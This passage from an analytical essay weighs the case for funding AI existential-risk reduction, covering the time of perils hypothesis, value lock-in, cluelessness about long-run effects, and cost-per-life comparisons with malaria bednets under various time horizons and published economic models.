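In Thorstad's model, the astronomical case for AI therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, but the model doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to an immediate fall in risk and a 99 percent chance to constant risk should expect a gain of about 2v, which is 20 times the constant-risk figure. Rejecting the astronomical case requires either great confidence that risk won't fall or a refusal to let unlikely scenarios dominate the expected value.

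### Reasons to expect a safer future

Ord argues that humanity will either reduce the present risk or destroy itself. The same is true of a species about to die out, so the argument doesn't establish the time of perils hypothesis, which also requires a good chance of reaching the safer period.

Economic growth might be one way for an action today to make a lasting difference. The Global Priorities Institute summarizes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk first rises with economic growth and then falls. In the model, as people get richer, they value staying alive more than extra consumption, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. But risk falls only if this spending can reduce danger faster than growth adds to it, and the result holds for only some of the model's possible settings.

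Spreading to other planets is another possible route. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord and most others think these are a small part of the risk. Tarsney notes that it would protect much less against engineered diseases, wars or hostile AI, which could follow people from planet to planet.

He also gives a reason to expect new dangers. The existential risks that worry people most today were largely unimaginable a hundred years ago and came from growing technological power. If that continues, solving the current problems won't make later centuries safe. Two centuries of rising risk are a short record, but they count against the hypothesis.

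AI is a special case because it might end the danger as well as cause it. An AI system that reliably pursued human goals might detect an engineered virus early, design a vaccine in days, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival AI. If so, humanity would have to get through the arrival of advanced AI only once, and doing so safely would be worth far more than surviving one ordinary dangerous century, because it would also make later centuries safer.

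For this to work, AI must also reduce the other risks. If AI stopped being dangerous but Ord's one-in-30 risk from pandemics recurred every century, humanity would last about 30 centuries on average. That is longer than if total risk stayed constant, but about 300 times shorter than if total risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century.

The protection would also have to keep working. If people replaced the protecting system once a century, and each replacement had a 1 percent chance of going catastrophically wrong, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average. For humanity to last 10,000 centuries, that chance would have to be at most 1 in 10,000. No institution or software has a track record anywhere near that long, although an AI system might be much better than people at checking its successors.

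### Values that last for ages

A stable AI system could preserve particular values or a particular government for a very long time, a possibility called lock-in. Human values drift partly because people die and their children disagree with them. Software doesn't have to die, and it can be copied exactly, with automatic checks to correct errors. A government run by such a system might avoid the succession crises, coups and slow changes of opinion that have ended past regimes.

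Lock-in requires more than exact copying. The system must still apply its goals to situations its designers never imagined, and two faithful copies might interpret the same instruction differently. It must also defeat every rival and survive every accident. These are reasons to expect most regimes to fail eventually, even with AI, but a regime could last a thousand years before failing. Claims about the next million years are much more uncertain.

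Lasting safety could also bring lock-in, because anything powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe for 10,000 centuries could probably prevent many other changes too, including improvements. If the protecting system enforced bad values, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis that AI could end the time of perils is therefore also a reason to care about its goals and who controls it.

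Lock-in would make some ordinary reforms more important if they came just before it. In a chapter summary included in Tremlett's thread, Browning and Veit argue that if AI systems might fix today's values in place, people urgently need to make sure those values include concern for animals. But bad values could also become permanent in such a period, so the prospect of lock-in raises the stakes of acting without making it any clearer what to do.

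### Not knowing whether an effect is good or bad

All these calculations assume that the action makes the future better. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asked in 2016 what follows if people can't tell.

Not knowing an action's long-term effects often doesn't matter when deciding whether to take it. Stopping to help a stranger delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore who is born. After a few centuries, the whole population may consist of different people than it otherwise would have. But there is no reason to think they will be better or worse off, so the possible long-term benefits and harms cancel out, and the decision can be based on the immediate good.

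Greaves was more worried about what she called complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons on both sides and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives with bednets affects population growth, politics and the environment for generations, and there are arguments that the total effect is good and arguments that it is bad.

AI work has the same problem. Safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make companies confident enough to release more powerful systems sooner. Warnings about how powerful AI will be might lead governments to regulate it or to race to build it.

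If an action has a chance h of a gain G and otherwise causes an equal loss, its expected value is

**(2h − 1) × G**

With h at 51 percent, the expected value is 2 percent of G. If G is the whole future, 2 percent is still enormous, so doubt about the direction of an effect does not by itself defeat longtermism. Longtermism has more trouble when a person can't say that h is above 50 percent. If any figure from 45 to 55 percent seems equally defensible, the expected value could be anywhere from −0.1G to +0.1G.

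A small certain benefit of 0.01G would not settle whether to act, because the range would then run from −0.09G to +0.11G and still include both good and bad results. Someone in this position has no more reason to act than to refrain, however large G is.

The most important effects of an action may also be ones nobody has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni, Thorstad and others developed this problem, called unawareness, in 2025. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they had no idea how much science and industry would matter.

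Greaves and MacAskill reply that failing to think of a possibility is like lacking any other information. A person can act rationally on what they know, even if learning more would change the decision. They also suggest grouping everything unforeseen into one catch-all possibility and giving it a probability and a value.

That value is hard to choose. Setting it at zero assumes that unknown benefits and harms balance exactly. For a new drug, doctors can use the record of unexpected side effects from earlier drugs. No such record exists for attempts to improve the world thousands of years from now, and the few historical examples, such as the medieval one, are not encouraging.

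A different reply is that preventing extinction is safer than other long-run plans because it leaves decisions to later people, who will know more. Thorstad makes a related point about the asteroid search. To know whether preventing extinction is good, people only need to know whether humanity's continued existence is good.

Whether a larger human future is good may depend on how people treat animals, and perhaps digital minds, in centuries that nobody can forecast. Browning and Veit point out that people already kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived, and that many of these animals suffer. For that future to be good, later people would also have to use their better knowledge well. Even if survival is good, a particular project might fail to make it more likely. For example, someone could use technology for deflecting asteroids to aim one at Earth.

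If cluelessness about long-run effects makes it impossible to judge AI work, it may also make it impossible to judge bednets. Thorstad replies that for most everyday decisions the long-run effects are small in expectation, so people can decide based on the immediate benefits. This reply works for bednets, whose main justification is the children they save now, but not for the astronomical argument for AI work, which requires long-run effects that are both very large and predictably good.

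## The case for reducing AI risk when the horizon is cut short

Most doubts about the far future do not affect arguments that leave it out. Human extinction would kill the roughly 8.2 billion people alive now, which would be reason enough to prevent it even if no one else were ever born. Whether reducing AI risk is a better cause than fighting malaria depends mainly on how much the risk falls per dollar spent.

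### Counting only people now alive

Suppose a project costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people alive today, it saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each, though there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it saves nobody.

GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates that the $1 billion or more it has directed to malaria prevention will save over 235,000 lives. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* puts the recent average at about $5,000 per life saved. On these figures, the AI project does about four times as much good per dollar.

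Both the risk reduction and its cost are assumptions. If the reduction is ten times smaller, the project saves 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each. The cost per life is also $12,000 if the original reduction costs $10 billion, and about $120,000 if both changes apply. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI work, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, gives the $12,000 figure. If future people aren't counted, their estimate makes AI work more than twice as expensive per life as malaria prevention.

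To match GiveWell's 235,000 lives, $1 billion has to lower the risk by about 1 in 35,000. The next table shows the cost per life for four estimates of the risk by 2100 or over the next century.

| Risk from AI | If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $3,200 | $32,000 |
| 3% (median AI specialist) | $410 | $4,100 |
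| 10% (Ord) | $120 | $1,200 |

The estimates from Ord and from Greaves and MacAskill also cover catastrophes that leave people alive, so the rows that use them make reducing AI risk look somewhat cheaper than it is.

### What a government would pay

Governments accept a much higher price per life than charities do. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the test that US agencies use for safety rules, which relies on estimates of how much people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

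Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply at least a 17 percent chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

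They propose a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine research, laboratory safety, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
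3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefits therefore exceed the costs by about 60 percent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are not counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

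The 0.1-point reduction is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if the reduction were below about 0.06 points. The result also has little bearing on AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize.

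At $10 million per life, $1 billion of spending passes this test for the United States if it saves 100 Americans, which takes a risk reduction of only about 1 in 3.3 million. Matching malaria prevention takes a reduction almost 100 times as large. The whole package saves about 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. That price is well worth paying for a rich country's government, but a donor could save more lives with the same money by funding bednets.

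### How much to spend on AI alone

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best level of spending on AI risk. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. They should keep adding to safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. At that point,

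**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more on safety, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 years of consumption at the American average of about $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

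In the full model, effectiveness changes with spending. The baseline assumes that half of the 1 percent risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
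| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1 percent, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, and the other inputs are at their baseline values. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

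However, the recommended shares are inconsistent with the value of life they assume. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, where the formula compares ten years of lost consumption with a value of life measured in single years. The average share in the January 2026 interview was still about 8 percent.

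With the units matched and everything else unchanged, the baseline justifies no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP.

This is weaker evidence against AI safety work than it looks, because Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk very little. On that assumption, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or about 1 in 12 million for each $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the reduction per $1 billion is more than 100 times higher. On their figure, $1 billion would save an expected 3,300 American lives, worth $33 billion at the same value of life. A government could therefore have good reason to fund the most promising few billion dollars of safety work but no reason to spend 8 percent of GDP on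 it.

In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the planner would give up even more, 70 percent or more of consumption every year, to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. But that planner is protecting an indefinitely long and prosperous future, so the result belongs with the long-horizon arguments.

### One project, five cut-off points

The next table returns to the project that costs $1 billion and lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. It counts only years of life before each cut-off and assumes that the catastrophe would otherwise strike at once. The bednet column assumes that saving a child costs $5,000 and adds 60 years of life, and it leaves out any descendants.

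| Cut-off | AI project, cost per year of life | Bednets | Projection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $120 | $500 | World population over a decade |
| Deaths of everyone now alive | $30 | $80 | Death rates over several decades |
| 2100 | $14 | $80 | World population over 74 years |
| 1,000 years | $1 to $7 | $80 | Whether fertility recovers, and the risk of later catastrophes |
| None | $7 to $10^-13 | $80 | All of these, plus growth, space settlement, digital minds and how long the benefit lasts |

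The second row uses an average of 40 remaining years per person, the figure in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The $7 figures are based on fertility staying at 1.5 children per woman forever, and the $1 figure is based on a steady population of 10 billion. The lowest figure uses Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24 future lives.

Some analysts choose a cut-off deliberately. According to *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes counts no benefits from existential risk work after 3023. The post argues that the benefits fade within decades, like those of health programs.

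On the worked example's assumptions, the AI project beats bednets at every cut-off. If $1 billion buys only a tenth as much risk reduction, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the project costs $1,200, $300 and $140 per year of life in the first three rows, which is worse than bednets. It then beats bednets only if people born after 2100 are counted.

Errors in population projections hardly affect the first three rows. Even the early population peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect would raise the cost in the 2100 row by only a few dollars. The timing of the catastrophe matters more. If it would come after eight years rather than immediately, the project would gain only a fifth as many years of life before the ten-year cut-off.

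### Objections, and a reply from short timelines

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work lowers the risk of extinction. Engineers can count the failures of a particular kind that they have fixed, but if the world survives, we can't tell whether their work prevented a catastrophe or none was coming. Jones's simulations draw the effectiveness of spending from a wide range, which shows how much effectiveness matters but gives no evidence for any particular value. Estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of 100 in the table of costs per life, and forecasters who debated the risk for months barely changed their estimates.

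Other causes also look good on a short horizon, and some have better evidence. Shulman and Thornley point out that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This estimate doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. They expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost less than that.

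Some large donors fund both kinds of work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was also expanding its work on AI when it published *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). One reason it gives for the increase is GiveWell's stronger feedback loops. Another is that powerful AI, if handled safely, might make the world so much richer that health charities will need less money later. Coefficient Giving will pay up to about $100 per year of healthy life for health projects. The worked example meets that standard at $30 per year of healthy life over the lives of people now alive, but if the project is ten times less effective, the cost rises to $300 and it fails.

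Supporters of work to reduce AI risk can reply that if powerful AI is only a few years away, the forecasts that matter cover periods short enough for forecasters to have a track record. Demographers project world population a decade ahead with small errors, and trends in technology costs are informative over ten years. If the danger is nearer, reducing it is also more valuable to people now alive.

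*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* shows how much the cost of saving a year of life can depend on when the risk falls. It assumes that a 1 percent risk of extinction is spread evenly over a century and that $1 billion cuts one year's risk by a hundredth. The expected gain is about 330,000 years of life, at a cost of about $3,000 each. The paper reports a higher average cost, $9,200, because its average includes a few scenarios in which the money achieves almost nothing and the cost per year of life is very high. If the same 1 percent risk fell entirely within the next ten years, each year's risk would be ten times as high and the cost would drop from $3,000 to about $300.

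The reply is right about population and partly right about timing. Forecasters have a track record on AI progress over a few years, but the 2022 tournament showed that it is poor. Nobody has a track record, at any horizon, of predicting whether powerful AI will cause a catastrophe or how much $1 billion would change the odds. Short timelines also leave less time for work on reducing the risk to help. In Jones's model, cutting the time available from ten years to five raises the remaining risk from 0.67 percent to 0.78 percent, even though people spend a slightly larger share of their income on reducing it each year.

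### Which priorities change

On a short horizon, extinction is no longer much worse than other very large catastrophes. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. The first is almost as bad as the second if only the present generation counts, but Parfit thought extinction was far worse if future generations count equally.

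Nuclear war therefore becomes a higher priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance that it would permanently destroy humanity's potential at only 0.1 percent. Refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild become a lower priority, since they would save almost none of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should still build refuges if citizens want them for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

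AI safety work stays near the top of both lists, but its aims shift. Preventing an AI-designed plague matters on any horizon. A permanent dictatorship that used AI to stay in power would count only for the harm it did before the cut-off. Over ten years, it might be no worse than an ordinary dictatorship, because its permanence would not count.

Shortening the horizon matters most for how fast to develop AI. Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper counts only people now alive and often favors moving quickly, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligent AI might be able to cure disease and aging. If AI could prevent those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.76 percent of the population, and a one-point cut in risk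 would justify a delay of only about 16 months.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. When the risk falls over time, the best choice in his models is usually to delay the launch by months or a few years.

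The 97 percent figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years of life at 3 percent a year, it would be about 44 percent even with the full 1,400. Slides by Jones (2025) show a similar sensitivity in the one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. That risk is 33 percent on one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and 2 percent or less if it loses value faster. If AI also halved death rates, people would accept about 25 percent even in the second case.

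Bostrom's argument for speed leaves out future generations, but it still depends on a projection of more than 1,000 years, because it assumes that people alive today will stay healthy and their world will stay safe for that long.
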